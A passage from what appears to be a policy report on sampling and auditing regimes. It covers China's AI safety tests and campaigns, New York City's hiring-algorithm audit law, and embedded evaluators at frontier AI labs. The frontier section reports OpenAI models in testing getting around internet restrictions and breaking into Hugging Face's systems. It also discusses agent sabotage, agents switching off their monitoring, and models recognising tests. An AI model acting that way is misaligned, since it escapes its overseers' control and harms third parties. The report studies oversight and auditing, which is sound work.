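Evaluators would need about 30,000 questions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Even then, a single bad answer, however dangerous, would not fail the model, because it would count as one of the permitted failures.

The overall score can also hide a failure concentrated in one area. If three risks have 50 questions each in a bank of 2,000, they would account for about 75 of the 1,000 questions in the sample. A model could fail all of those and still pass comfortably, provided it did well on the rest.

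The refusal test is stricter. The bank of questions that a model should refuse must contain at least 500 questions, including 20 on each of the 17 core-values and discrimination risks. A model that wrongly answered all 20 questions on one risk would usually pass, but one that did so on two risks would almost always fail.

Setting a separate pass mark for each risk would close this gap in the main test, but the test would need more questions. A risk with 50 questions in the bank contributes about 25 to the sample. Even if all 25 answers were acceptable, that would rule out only failure rates above about 11 per cent.

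### Who writes the questions

The 90 per cent mark allows up to one in ten answers to the test questions to be unacceptable. Those questions deliberately cover sensitive subjects, while most people use AI services for homework, office work or shopping, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. It could be much higher for someone who keeps rephrasing a request until the model answers it. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, evaluators would need a random sample of real conversations, which would raise privacy problems and still reveal little about rare but dangerous requests.

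Providers can build the question bank and test their own models, because the standard does not require an independent body to do either. The standard applies to providers, and regulators and third-party evaluators can use it as a reference. The organisations that helped draft it include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

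This creates a risk that providers will train for the test. One suggested safety measure is for providers to keep a bank of questions that provoke risky answers, use it to improve the model, and test again. That is sensible during development, but if the same questions appear in the final assessment, the model may have learned the answers without becoming safer on similar questions. KPMG gained a similar advantage from the leaked inspection lists.

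The standard calls for updating the test banks at least monthly, which gives some protection if the new questions are really different. A hidden bank, written by people with no stake in the result, would protect better. It would also make scores comparable, because two providers can now both report 95 per cent after using questions of very different difficulty.

Model updates cause a further problem, because providers are supposed to have a system for repeating their own safety assessment after "important" updates, and someone has to decide which updates are important. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and change their models so often. For models that run on phones, the standard also requires software on the device that checks answers against a list of keywords and keeps safety logs. The provider must send updates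 when the phone connects to a network and remind users who have gone a long time without a major update.

### Drawing both the firm and the inspector by lot

China has another sampling method that could suit AI services. In "double random" inspections, authorities choose both the firms and the inspectors at random and publish the results. The Yunnan provincial government's *2025年度云南省市场监管领域省级部门“双随机、一公开”抽查工作计划（182项）* lists 182 inspection tasks for 2025. The planned rates include at least 1 per cent of restaurants, 10 per cent of law firms, 30 per cent of e-commerce platforms and all plasma collection centres. For law firms, the province chooses the firms and local offices choose the inspectors.

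Choosing inspectors by lot makes it harder for a firm to cultivate a friendly one. The same person is also less likely to return, which should reduce the familiarity problem seen in Florida's restaurants and American device factories. Random assignment also lets an authority fairly compare how strict its inspectors are. But this only works with a large enough pool of qualified people. A local office with two AI specialists would gain little from drawing lots between them.

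The method can give firms different odds of inspection. The plan in the Wuhan Economic and Technological Development Zone's *关于印发《武汉经济技术开发区市场监管领域2025年度部门联合双随机抽查工作计划》的通知* (2025) calls for departments to inspect low-risk firms less often, and firms with high risk or poor records more often. This is stratified sampling, with firms grouped by risk score.

The Wuhan plan also aims to limit the burden on firms, citing national guidance on inspections of businesses. Departments are to combine their visits where possible, so that police, fire and health officials can inspect a hotel together. The plan does not cap the number of visits to one firm. A strict cap would make the burden more predictable, but it would weaken deterrence, because a firm that had used up its visits would know it was safe until the next year. An exception for complaints or signs of danger would preserve some deterrence. The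 Wuhan plan similarly lets departments arrange extra inspections when a new risk appears.

Neither plan shows the internet regulator using double random inspection for AI services. The Yunnan plan includes police checks on organisations connected to the internet and inspections of 3 per cent of online cultural businesses, but no inspections of AI services and no tasks for the internet regulator. Two local plans from 2025 are not enough to establish what happens nationally, but the regulator also does not mention drawing lots in its accounts of its 2026 enforcement campaign.

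### Removals and penalties

That campaign began in April 2026. According to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the first phase targeted unfiled models, weak safety filters, the poisoning of data that AI systems use, and missing labels on AI-generated content. By early July the authorities had taken action against more than 14,000 AI products, including websites, apps and agents. They had also removed nine open-source datasets and more than 1,300 AI-related goods from sale or download.

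Officials found violations through company self-checks, patrols, technical screening and tips from the public. Beijing combined all four. Jiangsu opened a special complaints channel, and Guangdong also used on-site supervision and summoned companies to meetings. These methods are targeted and complaint-based, so they cannot show how common violations are across all AI services.

The 14,000 products are almost nine times the 1,586 services and applications on the two lists at the end of June. The comparison is rough because the campaign covered many kinds of violation, and the regulator did not report how many products were unfiled. Still, it suggests that there are far more AI products than the lists offer as a sampling frame.

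App stores help fill this gap. Huawei's store now checks whether a generative AI app has filed and whether it labels its output. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) reports that Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo also spot-check and retest apps already on sale. A store can examine apps the regulator does not know about, and removing an app cuts it off from many of its customers. But stores do not control websites or models that people download directly.

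The second phase of the campaign focused on false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to children. By early September the authorities had taken action against more than 2,400 websites and apps and more than 49,000 accounts. In one group of cases, the profiles and conversations of AI characters contained pornographic material. Products whose operators refused to correct such problems faced warnings, fines, removal or closure. The published account does not give the size of the fines or say how many products received each penalty, so readers cannot work out what a provider can expect to lose by breaking the rules.

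The published figures do not show whether the sampling tests make services safer. In its notices, the regulator counts the services that completed filing, but not those that failed or withdrew. It does not separate filed services from unfiled ones in its enforcement reports. If filed services later caused fewer problems than unfiled ones, that would be some evidence that the tests work, although the difference may instead arise because careful companies are more likely to file.

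A random re-check would provide better evidence. The regulator could draw 59 of the 1,245 filed services by lot and put 1,000 new questions to each. If 5 per cent of the filed services were substandard, the sample would very probably include at least one. Independent graders would have to read 59,000 answers, which is a lot of work but much less than retesting every service. They could then compare their scores with those the providers reported, as researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. A cluster of reported scores just above 90 per cent would be suspicious, though some honest providers may stop improving a model once it passes.

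## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that screen job applicants with certain algorithms to have those tools audited for bias every year. Unlike China's internet regulator, the city keeps no central register, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023.

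### Which tools fall under the law

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, classify or rank people who apply for a job or promotion, or to make recommendations about them. It does not cover spreadsheets, spam filters or programs that only transcribe interviews. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the rules published with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), a tool does this only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

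Suppose an employer gives a computer's score 40 per cent of the weight in choosing whom to interview, and three other criteria 20 per cent each. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other criterion. A second employer uses the same software but gives the score 40 per cent and a recruiter's opinion 60 per cent. It needs no audit as long as the score never overrules the recruiter. Applicants cannot see these weights, and an employer could change the stated weights without much changing how it chooses whom to interview.

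Human involvement does not by itself exempt a company from the law, since a recruiter may read every application and still give the score the most weight. But outsiders can't easily disprove a claim of human involvement, and Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports a critic's view that a company can escape the law by making such a claim.

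### What employers have to do

An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The auditor cannot have helped develop, distribute or use it, and cannot work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. However, the employer or vendor can choose and pay the auditor, as polluting plants did under the old system in Gujarat.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often, which gives the impact ratio. These rows come from the City of New York's own worked example:

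| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. Ratios for small groups are unreliable. Selecting one more Native American woman would raise that group's ratio from 0.789 to 0.902. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, including this one.

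American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although doing so may break other laws. The city therefore looks for missing or inadequate audits, summaries and notices, not for biased tools.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website before using the tool. At least ten business days beforehand, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates may ask for a different selection process, but the employer has to provide one only if another law requires it.

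The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without a valid audit counts as a separate violation, so Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. Failures to notify candidates count separately and could add to that total.

Several employers can rely on one audit of a shared tool, as long as each gives the auditor any past data it has. The amount of auditing can therefore grow with the number of tools rather than employers, much as one filing in China can support many applications. But the city still has to check each employer's website and notices. The law places no duties on the vendors that supply most of the tools, partly because many are outside the city's jurisdiction.

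### What a missing audit means

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found audits posted by 18 (about 5 per cent) and notices posted by 13 (about 3 per cent).

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use an algorithm, or might give it too little weight for the law to apply. It may have sent its notices by email or put its audit on an obscure page. On the other hand, it may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have commissioned an audit and decided to keep the results private. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Based on the students' evidence alone, the number of employers that illegally failed to post an audit could be anywhere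 from 0 to 373.

A larger sample would not narrow this range. Searching 39,000 websites would have given the students a more precise figure for posted audits, but they would still not have known how many employers should have posted one. To find that out, somebody has to ask employers which tools they use and how they weigh the results, and be able to verify the answers.

The audits the students found are also a poor guide to hiring tools in general. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results had reason to keep them private, stop using the tool or decide that the law did not apply. An employer that posts a low ratio gives rejected applicants and federal regulators evidence for a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's penalties.

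### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) by the law firm DLA Piper.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. A technology vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports two complaints in two years. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the commissioner, told the city council in June 2025 that the department had not received a significant number. According to *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for the law, and was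 taking an "education-first approach".

Some complaints about hiring tools may never have reached the department. When state auditors posed as members of the public and called 311, the city's general hotline, about these tools, three-quarters of their calls did not get through to it. The vendor's post puts the number of test calls at 12, which would mean nine failures. With so few calls, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 43 to 95 per cent, but even 43 per cent would be bad. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

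Applicants also may not know that an algorithm assessed them, because an employer that ignores the law is unlikely to send the notice. The worst violators are therefore among the least likely to attract complaints.

The department carried out one review without waiting for complaints. It checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results.

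The department had detected about 6 per cent of the violations if all 17 were genuine, or 20 per cent if only five were, assuming its one case was among them. These figures are rough because Timko and Schmidt describe 17 potential violations of requirements, and one company could account for several. State auditors may also have missed some. Still, the gap is very large for a review of published documents, which are far easier to examine than the inside of an AI model. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

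All 32 companies came from lists published by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union of employers that had already posted audits. The review could therefore find poor audits, but not employers that had posted none. An employer may have been safer removing a poor audit than leaving it online. Columbia News Service mentions a public tracker that listed 25 companies with posted audits. Two of them later took their audits down, for unknown reasons.

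Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller concluded that the department could enforce the law proactively but rarely did. The Comptroller's reading seems better because the law lets the city's lawyers take violators to court without first receiving a complaint, and the department showed in its own review that it could at least check what employers publish.

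### What a violator could expect to lose

A complaint has been almost the only way to trigger an inspection of an employer that posts nothing. Suppose one in 100 employers breaking the law prompts a telephone complaint in a given year. If three-quarters of those calls never reach the department, and it confirms half of the violations it hears about, a violator has a one in 800 chance of being caught that year. Even with the maximum penalty of $547,500, its expected loss is about $680 a year. With a single fine of $1,500, the expected loss is less than $2.

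A bias audit almost certainly costs more than either amount, so the deterrence condition is not met. Fixing the hotline would quadruple the expected loss to only about $2,700.

The low chance of paying the maximum penalty is a bigger problem than the size of the penalty. If skipping the audit saves an employer $10,000, a 1.8 per cent annual chance of paying the maximum would remove the gain. The department could achieve that by inspecting one employer in 25 each year and detecting half of the violations. But it would have to penalize every day of the violation, and the Comptroller found that enforcement actions of any kind were rare.

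Employers who fear lawsuits are harder to deter. If keeping audit results private also spares an employer a 1 per cent chance of a $5 million discrimination claim, its gain from not complying rises from $10,000 to $60,000, and the chance of a maximum penalty needed to deter it rises to 11 per cent.

### The department's promises and the changes in 2026

The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to explain how to complain, train staff to handle complaints and track each complaint to its conclusion. It also agreed to consult the technology office, review bias audits more carefully, monitor whether employers renew them each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

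However, the department refused to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violators without them. It also declined to investigate every potential violation that state auditors had found, though it might look at some. The changes it accepted should raise the detection rate once a case reaches the department, but they do little to raise the inspection rate among employers that have posted nothing.

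The department defended its approach by saying it had limited resources and no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Limited resources are a serious reason, but the lack of evidence is a weak one, because a department that waits for complaints and receives almost none would have little evidence of violations even if they were common.

Since then, the department has gained more money and a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who took over in early 2026 and formerly headed consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the city council in May that the department had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, its highest number ever, with more posts to follow. But it planned to use the first new posts to implement major new laws, and the testimony's long list of recent cases included none under Local Law 144.

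Law firms expect more enforcement, though they also sell compliance advice and so have reason to stress the risk. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the new commissioner's early priorities and reports that the department has created a research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) describes an AI strategy that Levine outlined in the autumn, which emphasizes enforcing existing laws. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) was still discussing what would happen "if" the department carried out the Comptroller's recommendations. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

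A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 applies when a tool's output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, even if it does not outweigh every other criterion. Employers must name the tool and explain its purpose and the data it uses, but unlike in New York, they do not have to commission a bias audit. As a result, employers may disclose more tools but less about whether those tools discriminate. They will also still have to judge what counts as substantial.

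New York City already uses more active methods to enforce its law on time off work. It wrote to more than 56,000 employers about their duties, and according to The Polis Project, it flags those whose staff take unusually little sick leave. This risk-based selection can single out an employer even if no worker complains.

The department has no comparable data on hiring tools, but it could start by choosing 300 large employers at random and requiring each to disclose its tools and how much weight it gives their output. It could then compare the answers with the audits posted online. WilmerHale notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas, though it describes this power in connection with consumer cases. Some employers would understate the weight they give to a score, so inspectors would need to check part of the sample against hiring records. The department could then make its first estimate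 of how many employers illegally lack a posted audit.

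## Audits and resident examiners at frontier AI companies

Anyone can list the companies that develop frontier models, whereas New York City does not know how many employers its hiring law covers. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, and few companies have one. An authority can therefore examine all of them. If there are six and one is hiding a dangerous failure, inspectors who visit two at random will miss that company two times out of three, and visiting all six would cost only three times as much.

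The size of the possible harm is another reason to examine every company. A tax authority that misses one false return loses a little money, but a company whose model helped someone start a pandemic could never pay for the damage, so the threat of a fine is too weak a deterrent. Other industries with this problem, such as American slaughterhouses, have inspectors on site, and Charnock and colleagues point to similar arrangements in nuclear power and banking. They also cite an Illinois law, SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law.

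Auditors cannot examine everything inside a frontier AI company, so they still have to sample, in this case from training runs, experiments, documents and the actions of AI agents.

### What a clean sample leaves open

If an auditor reads the records of 3,000 tasks, drawn at random from the work of a company's internal AI agents, and finds no sabotage, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that sabotage occurs in fewer than about one task in 1,000. If the agents complete a million tasks a month, up to 1,000 cases of sabotage a month are still compatible with the clean sample. If the auditor would recognise only half of the cases, that limit doubles to 2,000. Even with perfect detection, lowering the limit to one task in a million would require three million clean records, which is all the work the agents do in three months.

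A limit of one in 1,000 may be good enough for clumsy code, but not if a single case could be catastrophic.

A random sample also consists mostly of ordinary work. If only 40 of the million tasks gave an agent the power to switch off its own monitoring, a sample of 3,000 would probably include none of them. Because those 40 tasks matter most, the auditor should put them in a separate group and read them all, which is a form of stratified sampling.

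Shared safeguards make auditing easier. If every agent runs inside the same containment system, an auditor who tries to break out of it learns something about every agent's tasks, much as a temperature record covers a whole batch of juice. A sensible audit would therefore test every shared safeguard directly and use random samples to measure how often they fail in daily use.

### Four levels of assurance

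Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mainly describe one system's properties. At the higher levels, they verify more for themselves and examine the whole organisation. The table's last column follows from what each level leaves unchecked.

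| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines particular systems, relying heavily on the company's information | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI | Systems the auditor did not examine, and weaknesses in how the company manages risk |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risks across the company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers | Faults in unsampled systems, and evidence the company hides |
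| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted across the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible | Well-concealed deception |
| AAL-4 | Checks enough to rule out any deception that would materially change the result | Not yet feasible | Dangers that neither the company nor the auditor knows how to test for |

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that AAL-2 and above call for audits that last months or longer and give auditors authority to interview staff about how procedures work in practice. Interviews can reveal that everyone ignores a documented safeguard.

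Auditors with more time can still miss a dangerous system if they examine only a sample. If one of a company's 200 internal systems has a disastrous fault, auditors who thoroughly examine 20 chosen at random have a one in ten chance of including it. They can improve those odds by asking staff which systems worry them, or by checking which have the broadest permissions. An AAL-2 report should still list the systems the auditors did not examine, because readers could easily assume a favourable opinion covers the whole company.

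AI audits also go out of date faster than most inspections. A company can change a model, its filters or an agent's permissions within days of an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically review things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor whatever changes daily.

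### Public inspectors or private auditors

Stein and colleagues see a reason to use private auditors where there is a lot to audit, as with radio devices, because private firms can expand as demand grows.

Stein and colleagues argue that private firms, under public oversight, should handle audits with established methods, such as checks of a company's governance or computer security, and tests that need only outside access to a model. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations that need access to a model's internal workings, because the information is sensitive and the companies' claims are expensive to verify.

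The volume argument is therefore weak at the frontier, where there are few companies to examine. A better argument for private auditors is their expertise and speed, which Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone can match. But they too want public backing, through a body modelled on the PCAOB that inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. They also propose standard contracts, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies.

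### The first examiners on site

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models shortly before release, through the kind of interface customers use. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock et al., September 2026) argues for putting evaluators inside the company, with access like an employee's. Evaluators there could help catch incidents like one that summer, when OpenAI models in internal testing got around restrictions on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

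Two short pilots came before the current arrangements. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not query the model involved or directly access data about the infrastructure. They had too many records to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

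The March result is encouraging because one person found real vulnerabilities in three weeks, but it does not show how many that person missed. A second evaluator working separately on the same system would give some idea of that number. If the two found mostly different vulnerabilities, many others would probably remain.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting evaluators permanently and compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own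 risk-assessment team, and that the company cannot veto their reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four work within an agreed scope, and their terms differ considerably from Anthropic's and from one another.

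| Assessor | What it can examine | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, with nearly the same access as the company's risk team | The company can remove sensitive details |
| METR at OpenAI | At first, one very large training run, within which METR sets its own priorities | OpenAI can remove confidential details and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | As above, and OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
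| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, and selected tests of whether models behave as intended | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Transluce will be there for six weeks from early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but the two organisations plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

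NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also judged the programme much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees but welcomes the work, since nobody forced OpenAI to invite the assessors. Both points seem right. The four projects could find serious problems but cannot support a general claim that OpenAI is managing its risks well.

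### Who chooses what the examiners see

The PCAOB does not let an accounting firm influence which audits it inspects. OpenAI's assessors have less freedom over what they inspect. METR can decide what to look for, but only in one training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A very large run is a sensible risk-based choice, but a clean result would provide no information about OpenAI's other runs.

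Transluce can request more access during its assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can see where the assessment has gaps. Transluce can also take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. Charnock and colleagues would go further and have developers grant every request unless they can give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing.

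*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. The delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use. But it would be harmful if the company fixed only the examples in the auditor's sample and the report then described the problem as solved. Auditors can guard against this by drawing a new sample after the fix.

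Redaction has already caused difficulty at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help competitors move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to the findings, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

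An earlier review had weaker protections but no redactions. The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic remove any passage or stop publication. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, so they had less to reveal. Examiners with more access may have to withhold more of the evidence, which leaves readers to trust their judgement.

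How much trust METR deserves is disputed. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to people at AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges wrote in September, before the October terms gave METR the right to publish without a veto. Those terms do not resolve the objection about authority, because METR is at Anthropic by invitation and, unlike a bank supervisor, does not work for a government that can impose penalties.

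Payment from the company being evaluated could also compromise evaluators' independence, as it did among Gujarat's auditors. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to provide more evaluators, although *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

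Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. At a minimum, the evaluators would check the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and whether models behave as their developers intend throughout training and use. The company could remove sensitive details from the report but not criticism, and it would have to publish its response. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government body if that did not resolve them.

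If ten frontier developers each hosted two teams of six, the scheme would need 120 of the few hundred people who now work full-time on independent evaluation. Having fewer developers would reduce the staff needed much more than having each developer make fewer models, because a team that already understands a developer's systems needs less preparation to examine its next model.

### Evidence beyond a model's answers

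Some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, which lowers the detection rate of any audit that relies on their answers. More test questions do not solve this, because every question has the same weakness.

The main reply is to examine other evidence as well. Apollo Research plans to check whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subversion, meaning attempts to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. It will also look for such attempts during internal use, when the models were doing real work. Transluce can read transcripts from past training and evaluation runs, as well as the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

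Staff are another source of information, since researchers may remember an odd result that never reached a report or know that colleagues routinely dismiss a certain alarm. OpenAI's rule on confirming staff conversations makes staff a less useful source, because Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee said unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo proves it another way. Apollo can still say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

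Records and interviews can also miss faults, because a log contains only what somebody decided to record, and staff may not know what their agents did. But a fault that a test misses may still leave traces in a training record, so an auditor who uses several kinds of evidence has a better chance of finding it. Nobody has measured the detection rate of an embedded assessment, so the size of this improvement is unknown. A company could help measure it by planting known faults, without telling the assessors where, and counting how many they find.

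### Questioning staff about selected work

AI now writes at least three-quarters of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to company figures that Bodkin and colleagues cite. People may approve work they do not understand and miss an accidental flaw or deliberate sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to find out how often this happens.

The auditors, ideally outsiders working inside the company, select one contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains a model. Hundreds of AI agents may have worked on it. The auditors study the code, results and decision records without telling the people responsible. They then call those people to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, at short enough notice that nobody can learn the material beforehand.

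The meeting resembles an oral examination. Staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it fails. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. Not everyone has to understand everything, but someone must be able to explain each important aspect. Staff are not expected to explain a model's behavior more deeply than the field as a whole can.

The team would pass, pass on condition that it fills certain gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depends on the work, including release for internal use, until the team had fixed the problems. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release systems, and the company might have to withdraw earlier releases. The results would not count against anyone in performance reviews, which should make people more willing to admit what they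 do not know.

Auditors would choose some contributions because they are important or seem to have had little human review, and others at random. They could cancel a targeted audit if they found good evidence of understanding while preparing for it, but they would have to complete the random ones. Otherwise, they might skip teams that seemed competent and overestimate the failure rate.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure:

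| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They consider 17 audits a quarter a modest budget, and it is enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding but less useful for detecting a smaller problem. If 5 per cent of contributions would fail, 17 audits have only a 58 per cent chance of finding a failure. If all 17 audits find no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, it would take 459 audits to have a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure.

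The table assumes that one failure does not make another more likely. In practice, failures may cluster in a team that works too fast or depended on one expert who has left. Stratified sampling by team would stop the auditors from missing such a team by chance.

As AI produces more work, the number of audits in the table stays the same, but more failures go uncaught. If 5 per cent of 10,000 contributions would fail an audit, 90 random audits should find only four or five of those 500. The penalties therefore apply to the unit and its way of working as well as to the failed contribution.

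The prospect of an audit may also make people check their work more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions relied less blindly on automation. They also found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code rose while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line, but their data don't address whether audits would help. A team can understand its work perfectly and still have built something dangerous, so these audits supplement safety tests rather than replace them.

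### Spot-checks of training computations

An auditor may also want to know whether a company trained a model the way it says it did. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper about how governments could enforce rules on large training runs. A model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, change throughout training. Shavit suggested that the training chips should occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in a form inspectors could later retrieve. The developer would also keep enough information about the run, such as the data and settings, to show how it produced those snapshots.

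An inspector could then pick a random segment of the training run, start from the recorded weights and repeat the computation. If the result matches the next recorded weights, the developer's account of that segment is accurate. The developer has to commit to the whole record before learning which segments the inspector will choose. Otherwise it could revise only those segments, as KPMG did with its audit files.

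Suppose the record of a training run has 10,000 equal segments and the developer has falsified 1 per cent of them. An auditor who repeats 299 segments chosen at random has a 95 per cent chance of including a false one, using about 3 per cent of the computation of the original run. But if the developer needed to falsify only one segment, perhaps to hide a brief period of training on forbidden data, the same spot-check would have only a 3 per cent chance of including it.

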